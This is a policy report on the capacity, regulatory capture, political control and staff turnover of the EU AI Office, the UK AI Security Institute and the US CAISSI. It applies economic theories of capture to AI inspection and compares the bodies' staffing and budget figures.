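# Capacity, capture and turnover among government inspectors and auditors of AI developers

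## Who inspects AI developers and what can weaken them

This report is about whether public bodies can check frontier AI developers competently and independently, and keep doing so. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three public bodies now test, question or supervise them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does research and testing inside a British ministry. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super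 Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Here, "inspector" means a public official who checks a company's conduct or product, with or without legal power to compel cooperation. This is a loose use of the word, since AISI describes itself as a research organisation and CAISSI works by agreement with the companies it tests. But the three bodies do overlapping work and are vulnerable to much the same problems.

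### What an inspection consists of

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. No single test is equivalent for an AI model. The harm a model can do depends on what people ask of it, the safeguards around it and how well its developer guards it, so an examiner needs several kinds of evidence.

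Inspectors usually start with documents. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Documents are easy to request and show how a company says it manages risk. But because the company supplies them, an examiner will want to test some of the information directly.

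In a test, examiners put questions and tasks to the model themselves. The AI Security Institute says it tests, among other things, how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. Testing before release leaves time to fix what the examiners find, and testing afterwards covers the product people use. Developers frequently hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from NIST, the standards institute that houses the American centre. They do this because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to, and a safeguard that works today may fail later.

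How much a test can find depends on the depth of access. The shallowest access is through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model and receive its answers. The deepest is to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since July, allows the Commission to ask for either, as well as source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The access may extend to everything that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the examiners' activity, since a company could use such logs to learn which questions the examiners ask and prepare its next model for them.

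Interviews with staff can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as whether a manager overruled a safety team. Under a provision of European law added in 2026 and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials of the AI Office may enter business premises, copy records, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. But the provision covers only certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, and extends only to premises inside the EU. The separate articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent right to enter or to interview. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which may bring in some of the same knowledge, but only if employees choose to use it.

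Inspectors examining security and internal controls check whether anyone could steal the model, whether an insider could misuse it, and whether the model itself could act outside its developer's limits. The August requests covered all three, with questions about how companies protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Inspectors cannot find out who has access to the server room by putting test questions to a model.

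### Who can compel, and who has to ask

The AI Office acquired its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Until then it could only engage informally with developers, according to Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to request the documentation the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The developer "shall supply" it. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, calls that title misleadingly modest in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For AI systems, the Act recognises a "simple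 request" that a company may decline to answer, but Article 91 has no such option.

If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger on the scale of the whole EU), it may evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the office to consult a board of member-state representatives first, then lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. As a last step, *Article 93*, in the same edition, lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it faces a fine. In urgent cases the Commission may also keep a model off the market on a provisional finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

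The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for companies that refuse to provide information or access. However, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists those refusals under the 3 per cent maximum, and Mondaq interprets the article the same way, so the higher figure is probably right.

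These powers are strong in law, but it is unclear whether the office can use them. In September 2026 the Commission was still building the secure environments in which it plans to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade-press report. Without somewhere secure to store a model's weights, the office would gain little from a right to inspect them.

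AISI and CAISSI rely on developers to grant them access voluntarily. AISI attributes its early and privileged access to "close collaborations with AI companies" and cites no power to demand it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official description, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers and makes the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It also gives CAISSI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small body therefore tests American developers and advocates for them abroad. The two jobs need not conflict in any given case, but people would be wary of a car-safety agency that also had a mandate to resist foreign car-safety rules.

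Voluntary access can still allow extensive testing. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and Tom's Hardware reported that every major US frontier developer was taking part. Much of this happened without a statute requiring it. The weakness appears only when a company refuses access or narrows its terms, because the examiners then cannot compel it to do more. They also have a constant incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Outsiders may be unable to tell what the companies have agreed to. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported the next day that it had released neither the document nor the metrics.

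### Public inspectors and private auditors

A third-party auditor is a private body, separate from the developer, that checks the developer against a standard. It normally works under a contract with the developer and sees what the contract allows. A public inspector answers to a government, and the company cannot replace an inspector it finds too strict. An embedded evaluator falls between the two, as an outside examiner who works inside a developer with continuing access. An embedded evaluator may see far more than a visiting inspector but depends on the developer for workspace and system access.

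European law mixes these roles. For some high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission delegates the work to notified bodies, which are assessment organisations that a public authority has designated. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that these bodies must be independent of the company they assess. Yet under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, the company pays the notified body directly. The notified body therefore has a reason to satisfy the company, but also the Commission, which can withdraw the delegation at once if the work is poor. Experiments in other industries offer some evidence about which incentive is stronger.

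The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models, but few people can examine a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one. The July regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is a sensible compromise if a strict ban would leave nobody to appoint, though it leaves much to the Commission's judgement.

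### Four ways for oversight to weaken

Capacity is the staff, skills, money, computing power and access that a body has for its task. Christoph judged in May 2026 that the AI Office had too few resources for its mandate, because its unit for the riskiest models was small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. If a developer gave AISI early access to its models, withdrew the offer after a critical report, and restored it once the next report was milder, that would be capture even if nobody took a bribe. Cultural capture is a subtler form that works through shared outlook, status or personal ties, without any exchange of favours.

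Political control means that elected or appointed leaders direct a body's work. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported in November 2026 that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics feared that the centre might mute its findings in deference to industry. Others expected the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money. Because both outcomes are possible, the definition does not specify whom political control serves.

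Turnover is the share of a body's staff or leaders who leave in a given period. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. The first left within days of his appointment, and his successor left after a few months.

A regulator may be lenient because industry has captured it, because it has too few staff, because its political superiors have told it to be, or because a company's arguments persuaded it. CAISSI, for example, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The centre may have lost the people who write the reports, been instructed to stop, or come under pressure from companies. Its staff may also have decided for themselves that a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyber attack would help attackers. These explanations look the same from outside but call for different remedies. More money would help an understaffed centre but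 not one under orders. A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work or lobby for regulated firms, addresses capture but could make a staff shortage worse. If the staff stopped publishing because they thought the reports would help attackers, and they were right, no remedy is needed.

The causes can also overlap. When the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the American centre in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". On its face, this is political control, because a minister announced a softer line. It would also be capture if companies had brought the change about, but a press release is not enough evidence to tell. Companies do not always want a weak examiner. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because it values the testing, or perhaps because it prefers a voluntary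 examiner to a regulator that can impose fines.

The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it oversees, is just as hard to interpret. AISI's chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A sceptic will see these careers as a channel for cultural capture, but they also count as capacity, because AISI could hardly test a frontier model without people of this kind.

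### How to tell whether oversight works

Researchers who study inspectors in other fields have three main measures. They can count the violations inspectors find, but the count rises both when inspectors look harder and when companies behave worse. They can check the accuracy of reports by sending a second, independent team to the same site, but this is expensive and requires something both teams can measure in the same way. Or they can look at later harm, such as deaths, pollution or bank failures. The public cares most about harm, but it may come years after the inspection and has many other causes.

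No such series yet exists for AI. The AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026. AISI and CAISI enforce no binding rules on developers, so they have no violations to count in the ordinary sense. The American centre's count of 40-odd evaluations measures activity, and a body could double that number while missing every serious fault. A second team could in principle repeat an evaluation and compare results, but secrecy about unreleased models and test methods makes this hard for anyone outside government. Serious harms are too few and too varied to give a rate comparable across agencies or years.

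This section therefore has to rely heavily on evidence from factories, banks, mines and other inspected industries. A randomised experiment, which assigns inspectors or auditors to different rules by lot, can show that a rule caused a change in the place where researchers tried it. Statistical studies of past records cover more agencies and years, but they make it harder to separate cause from coincidence. An official inquiry can use documents and testimony to reconstruct how one failure happened, including motives that no dataset records, but it cannot show how often the same weaknesses did no harm.

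## Theory: why inspectors fall short or favour industry

Most theories of why regulators fail come from studies of American railways, utilities and banks. Some explain failure by industry pressure, others by gaps in what officials know, and others by officials' careers and friendships. An inspectorate can also fail because it has too few trained people, however honest they are.

### Concentrated interests and fading attention

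In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed instead that governments regulated to correct market failures such as monopoly and pollution. Stigler had earlier studied electricity regulation with Claire Friedland and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers.

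The economist Sam Peltzman explains the reasoning in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes €1 from each of 100 million consumers and gives €20 million to each of five companies. Learning about the rule would cost each consumer more than €1, so it is rational for them to stay ignorant. Anyone who organised a campaign would bear the cost but share the benefit with 100 million others. Each company can afford full-time lobbyists, and five companies can agree on a common position fairly easily. They can offer politicians campaign money or jobs after leaving office. Both sides have €100 million at stake, but the companies prevail because consumers offer politicians almost nothing.

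In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He expects that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that those rules will protect them from smaller rivals. He would rather leave most AI harms to the general law of contract, fraud and injury.

Peltzman thinks that Stigler's theory explains how agencies operate better than why they are created. American industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, which is hard to explain if they were acquiring regulation for themselves. Peltzman saw some of the politics at first hand in 1970–71, on a government committee that wanted more competition in road and rail freight. Truckers and their union lobbied hard for the existing rules, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain from reform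 did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that the lobbying had frightened his members, and the reform died. A concentrated interest can still lose, though in this case it took a crisis. As president a few years later, with inflation high and a bankrupt railway costing Congress billions, Ford revived the plan, and Congress soon enacted all of it.

The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology". For years, only experts pay attention to the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who feel confident that government can solve it. They lose interest as they gradually learn what a solution would require. Downs thought that the agencies governments create during the alarm usually outlive it. But fewer people then watch how those agencies deal with the industry.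 Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* presents capture as a natural consequence of too little public involvement.

Kwak (2014) gives an example in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. A coalition of hundreds of groups campaigned while Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010. Once the work passed to the agencies, the chair of the US derivatives regulator said that more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

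In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a similar decline within the agency, arguing that regulators pass through a life cycle. A young agency is zealous and often outmatched. As it loses public support, it becomes cautious and attached to procedure, and in old age it mainly protects the industry it deals with every day. One of his main pieces of evidence was an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged and to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

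Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter records an interested party's prediction and proves nothing about how the commission behaved. Their objection seems right, but Bernstein's mechanism may still be sound. It depends less on an agency's age than on its loss of outside support, and an AI inspectorate could lose that support within a few years of its founding.

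### The price of silence

Stigler's best-known examples were truck weight limits and occupational licensing, which American state legislatures wrote into law. An inspector can do less for a company than a legislature can, but can keep quiet about what it finds. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models this problem with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature cannot see the firm's true costs and relies on the agency to discover them. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge, and sometimes finds nothing. If it reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts the firm's profit. If it reports nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether the agency found nothing or hid what it found, and the firm keeps the money.

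An inspector reports honestly only if honesty is worth at least kG to them, where G is the value to the firm of hiding a finding and k is the share of G that can reach the inspector. This share is usually small, because cash bribes are illegal and a favour such as a future job costs the firm more than it is worth to the inspector.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspector finds a flaw that would delay a model's release by two months and cost the developer €40 million. If 2 per cent of that can reach the inspector, honest reporting must be worth at least €800,000 to the inspector. Fear of exposure may provide part of this. If hiding the flaw carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the inspector €2 million in lost career earnings, the expected loss is €200,000. Promotion, professional pride and conscience must make up the other €600,000. They would for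 many people, but an agency should not be designed to depend on that.

Under this condition, a cooling-off period that halved k would reduce the required amount to €400,000. Giving the same evidence to two inspectors would also help, because the developer would have to satisfy both out of the same €800,000. The developer could not do this if honesty were worth more than €400,000 to each inspector.

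Laffont and Tirole instead emphasise reducing what the firm has at stake. In their setting, this means contracts that make the firm's profit depend less on its costs, so it gains less by hiding them. But the firm then has less reason to be efficient. AI oversight would face a similar trade-off. If a bad finding led to a modest correction instead of a recall, developers would have less reason to seek an inspector's silence, but also less reason to avoid the fault.

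The model also corrects Stigler's account of which groups have power. According to an early summary of *The politics of government decision-making*, the group willing to pay the most does not automatically win. A group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and Laffont and Tirole measure that inefficiency by how much the firm knows that the legislature does not. One possible explanation is that the agency can only hide evidence, so it has little to offer a group that wants the evidence disclosed.

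The model fits AI testing imperfectly. It assumes that an inspector finds either proof or nothing, whereas a test of a frontier AI system may give an ambiguous result. An inspector who wants to please a developer may then need only to choose the more favourable interpretation. That is harder to detect than hiding evidence, and it probably raises the cost of keeping inspectors honest above what the simple condition suggests.

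### When only the company understands the product

An inspector who wants nothing from the industry may still depend on it for information. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2013) begins with the debate about financial reform after the crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or limit what they could sell, while opponents wanted government to leave the structure of finance alone. The middle course, which largely won, kept that structure but gave agencies more power and capacity to monitor it, so it relies on the agencies being able to understand what they monitor.

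McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), models the difficulty. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants, even without bribes or threats.

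In the model, strict regulators can also discourage self-regulation. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less because it fears that the agency will use the investment against it. For example, a developer might run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities if it expected the results to become grounds for a recall. A legal duty to run the tests would weaken this effect, provided that inspectors could tell a serious test from a token one.

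AI only partly meets McCarty's assumptions. Developers know far more than anyone else about how they train and test their models. But AISI runs its own tests, so it can learn things no company has told it. In McCarty's terms, independent testing is valuable even when it finds no faults, because it makes the inspector less reliant on the developer's account.

Kwak argues that social influence matters most where a subject is complex and an agency has little capacity, because officials who cannot judge the arguments rely on their impressions of the people making them. He says officials are more likely to accept a position from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network.

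Kwak supports each with experiments. Swiss army officer trainees who had been randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In a bargaining game, participants received better offers when experimenters labelled them "stars", supposedly because of their scores in a trivia quiz. Students playing a game of trust returned more money to partners with whom they had closer social connections. These experiments show that such influences exist, but they involved small stakes and no regulators. Kwak's evidence from finance is largely anecdotal. In 2010, for example, a bank regulator's employee was at a large financial institution when officials from the new consumer finance bureau visited. An executive took the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

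Cultural capture does not have to favour industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment and expect to confront polluters. An AI inspectorate's technical staff may admire the developers' work and have friends at those companies, but people who take a government salary to look for dangerous capabilities may also identify strongly with that task.

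### Two accounts of the revolving door

Kwak observes that financial regulators and the industry's representatives are often the same people at different points in their careers. The usual argument against this revolving door is that an official who hopes to join a company goes easy on it, and the company later rewards the favour with a job. In the Laffont-Tirole condition, such a job is one of the main ways for part of G to reach the inspector.

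The economist Yeon-Koo Che offered a different account in 1995. A company that hires a former regulator may want someone who understands the rules and the industry, so the prospect of such a job gives officials a reason to learn and to show what they have learned on difficult cases. Che even argued that a government might sensibly tolerate some collusion, because officials who hope to profit from evidence work harder to find it.

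David Salant also defended the revolving door, in a model of the same year, but for a different reason. A utility has to build a power station before it knows what prices its regulator will allow. If the regulator hopes to work for the utility one day, the utility has less to fear from building, because the regulator is less likely to hold prices down once the money is spent. Some apparent leniency may therefore benefit customers. The same reasoning would apply in McCarty's model to the developer that avoids safety testing for fear of how a hostile agency would use the results.

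Future jobs can increase both the reward for silence and the reward for honesty. In the earlier example, silence could bring the inspector €800,000. If reporting the flaw would add €900,000 to the inspector's expected earnings from all later employers, honesty would pay better even for an inspector with no conscience. Whether honesty pays better depends on how many employers value toughness and whether they can see who did the work. AI looks fairly unfavourable on both counts, because there are few frontier developers and an inspector whose findings stay secret has little to show anyone except the company inspected. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing reports may have made this worse. However, a growing market for third-party auditors would give tough inspectors other places to work. Researchers have since tested both accounts against career records in other industries.

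Officials also worry about their reputations while in office. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis that officials concerned for their careers may distort decisions to avoid visible criticism. A company will complain at once if an inspector is too strict, but leniency may draw no complaint until something goes wrong. The result can resemble capture even if the company has offered the inspector nothing.

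### What staff shortages do to deterrence

A shortage of inspectors can make breaking the rules profitable by lowering the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being caught in a violation and would then pay the maximum EU fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The expected fine is 0.3 per cent of turnover, or €30 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A violation worth more than that to the company would be profitable on average.

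The calculation assumes that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 10 per cent chance of losing €300 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €30 million. It also assumes that the fine is the only sanction. But the Commission can restrict or recall a model, and bad publicity may cost the company more than the fine, so actual deterrence should be stronger. The Commission can also impose less than the maximum fine, which would weaken it.

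With the same fine, an agency would need to detect one in three violations to deter those worth 1 per cent of turnover. If inspectors left and the detection rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the company in the example would gain from any violation worth more than €15 million. The effect would be the same if all the inspectors stayed but hid half of what they found. An outsider could not tell the understaffed agency from the captured one by the number of fines alone.

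Larger fines would in theory restore deterrence, but they also increase what a company gains if an inspector stays silent. Once an inspector has the evidence, avoiding a €300 million fine is worth at least €300 million to the company. If 2 per cent of that could reach the inspector, staying honest would have to be worth €6 million to them. A government that raises fines without also protecting its inspectors from temptation may therefore gain less than it expects.

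Turnover can reduce detection even when an agency replaces everyone who leaves. Suppose headcount stays constant, replacements start immediately, and all staff are equally likely to leave, at a rate of x a year. The share of staff with more than T years' service is then e^(−xT), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a hypothetical agency has 36 inspectors, each of whom needs 18 months of training. If 10 per cent leave each year, the number of trained inspectors is 36 × e^(−0.10 × 1.5), or about 31. If 30 per cent leave, it is 36 × e^(−0.30 × 1.5), or about 23. The agency would report 36 staff in both cases. The gap is wider for inspectors with more than five years' service, who would number about 22 at the lower exit rate and about 8 at the higher one.

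Even these figures somewhat overstate the agency's capacity, because trainees take up the time of trained colleagues. If each of the 13 trainees at the higher rate needed a fifth of an experienced inspector's time, the agency would have the equivalent of only about 20 trained people for inspections. People may also be most likely to leave just after training, when they become useful to developers. If the same number left each year but nobody left before completing the 18 months, the agency would have about 20 trained inspectors before subtracting time for teaching.

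Bernstein worried about agencies that grow old and comfortable, but an agency with high turnover has a problem too. Although its staff have had less time to befriend people in the industry, they also know less, so they depend more on the companies to explain what they are inspecting.

### When an accusation of capture holds up

Inspectors can be lenient for many reasons, so Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for anyone who claims capture. The claimant should first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The claimant should also give evidence that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

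Many accusations of capture fail on the last part because they offer a motive instead of evidence. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in favour of industry and joined a regulated company just over a year later. Capture is plausible, but the career move does not show what caused the votes. Stigler encouraged a similar shortcut when he argued that researchers should deduce a policy's true purpose from its effects. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss consider the old US regulation of airline entry perhaps the best case for capture, but even there they find proof of intent hard to find.

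Defining the public interest can be just as difficult. Kwak describes a Californian's lawsuit over Citibank's credit card late fees. While the case was under way, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that supported Citibank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. This looks like a regulator rescuing a company, but the rule arguably also served the public, since sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak therefore hesitates to say that the wider deregulation of finance was capture in the strict sense, although he believes the industry achieved much the same result.

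Anyone who cited CAISSI's unpublished reports as evidence that industry had captured it would have to meet all three requirements, including showing that developers had sought the change.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases. Companies rarely document an attempt to sway a regulator, and cultural capture counts only if companies deliberately set out to shape officials' views for their own benefit. The standard is good for deciding whether to accuse an agency of capture but less suitable for deciding whether to take precautions, since a cooling-off period may be worthwhile even if nobody can prove that a past official traded favours for a job.

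Where capture exists, they distinguish weak from strong by whether the public still benefits from the regulation. Suppose a regulation would bring the public €100 million a year in net benefits if industry had no undue influence. If influence reduces the benefit to €60 million, capture is weak, and the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. If influence turns the benefit into a net cost of €20 million a year, capture is strong, and the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or completely replacing it. In a later chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture.

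This distinction matters for Dickinson's argument because the risk of capture supports leaving AI to general law only if the captured rules would be worse than having no special rules. If capture were weak, repairing the rules would serve the public better than abandoning them. Carpenter and Moss add that capture can take a "corrosive" form, in which companies weaken rules or enforcement that would otherwise cost them money. If developers had done this to an AI inspectorate, abolishing it would remove any remaining constraint, so the remedy would be to replace it, even if the capture were strong.

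## Staff, money and pay: the records of the AI oversight bodies

When the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, about 36 people at the European Commission supervised the most capable AI models. Between July and October, news reports gave five different figures for the office's staff: 35, 37, 71, 125 and 145. Most of these are probably right, but they cover different groups of people, and at least one looks out of date. The British record is shorter, and the American record is much more about money than staff.

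### Counting the AI Office

The AI Office has six units, and two of them carry out most of its work on frontier developers. The AI safety unit deals with models that could pose systemic risks, and the regulation and compliance unit handles the AI Act's wider duties. The other four promote research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health. The European Commission's *European AI Office* web page put the office's staff at more than 125 in May 2026, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. That total also includes people who don't supervise any company, such as robotics specialists.

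Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported on 28 July 2026 that the safety unit had 36 people. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gave 37. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35 in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from the same month.

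The Commission's own figure is higher. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, answered a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament shortly before the powers began. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as saying that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She may have counted people the journalists left out, such as officials on loan from national governments, or a few people may have left by late July. The difference is small, but even an official count needs a definition of who belongs to the unit.

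The totals for the whole office are harder to reconcile. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In August 2026 a Commission official told Dagens PS that there were about 145. The office had therefore grown by at most about 20 people in most of a year, when it had planned to add 35 in a few months. In October an AFP report in The New Indian Express put the figure at around 125. AFP probably took that number from the Commission's website, where it had hardly changed since the previous autumn, so it probably doesn't mean that the office lost 20 people in two months.

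The most useful figure for judging supervision is the combined staff of the safety and compliance units, which was 71 in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If 36 of them worked in the safety unit, about 35 worked in compliance. Fewer than 71 people supervise frontier models, because the compliance unit has other work. Christoph points out that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act also make the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those inside very large online platforms.

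The AI Office is due to get more staff, though not as soon as some reports implied. On 31 July, AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* described an expansion by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offers about 40 posts over 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The 38 are probably much the same posts, so it is too early to add them to the 71. Not all of the new staff will be model testers, since the Commission is also looking for lawyers, paralegals and people to run the office's procedures.

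### The call for 160 supervisors

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who reports this, says Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not give the calculation behind the number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech business site, reported in September 2026 that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked for the same number in an open letter. The letter shows that the figure has support, but it is not a second estimate. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

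If the target of 160 refers to the safety unit alone, it is more than four times the unit's staff in July 2026, and the Commission would have to hire specialists much faster than it has so far. If it covers both units, they would have about 111 people at the end of 2027, provided the Commission filled all 40 posts and nobody left. They would then need another 49 over the next three years, which an institution as large as the Commission could easily hire.

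A hypothetical example shows why estimates of this kind vary so much. Suppose 15 developers each release four models a year, and testing each model takes five people one month. That requires 25 full-time posts. If each developer also needs three people to read its documents and follow up problems, the total is 70, almost exactly what the two units have now. If each test takes three months instead of one, the total rises to 120. If the developers also double their releases, it reaches 195. The number of staff needed therefore depends mostly on how many models the office tests and how thoroughly, and anyone proposing a headcount should state both assumptions.

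### Three budgets

The AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year and "long-term resourcing commitments" on a web page that does not date the figure. According to Transformer, it had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute now claims more than 100 technical staff. Most of its staff are therefore not testers, but some of them work on policy and on persuading the rest of government to act on test results, which is part of the institute's job.

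Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million for the AI Office, from a think tank called the Center for Future Generations, and compares it with the £100 million that AISI began with. The British sum is more than double, but AISI's annual budget is now £66 million. Transformer does not specify whether the €46.5 million is an annual figure. If it is, AISI's budget is about 1.6 times as large at the article's exchange rates.

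CAISI gets its money through its parent institute, NIST. According to the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year to September 2026, told it to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and allowed "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. That ceiling is about half of one per cent of NIST's money. The centre had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its budget stayed flat while the models it tests became far more capable. In April 2026, members of the House asked for more in fiscal 2027, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

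In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST planned to raise spending on the centre from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The starting figure is $1 million higher than the one Congress used, possibly because NIST counts some related spending. NIST said the money was meant to speed up AI innovation, promote foreign adoption of American AI and secure dominance over foreign competitors, so it is unclear how much of the increase would pay for testing. The White House was also asking Congress to cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

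A House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's Republican chairman wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have voted for the $100 million. The bill only authorises the money, so Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law.

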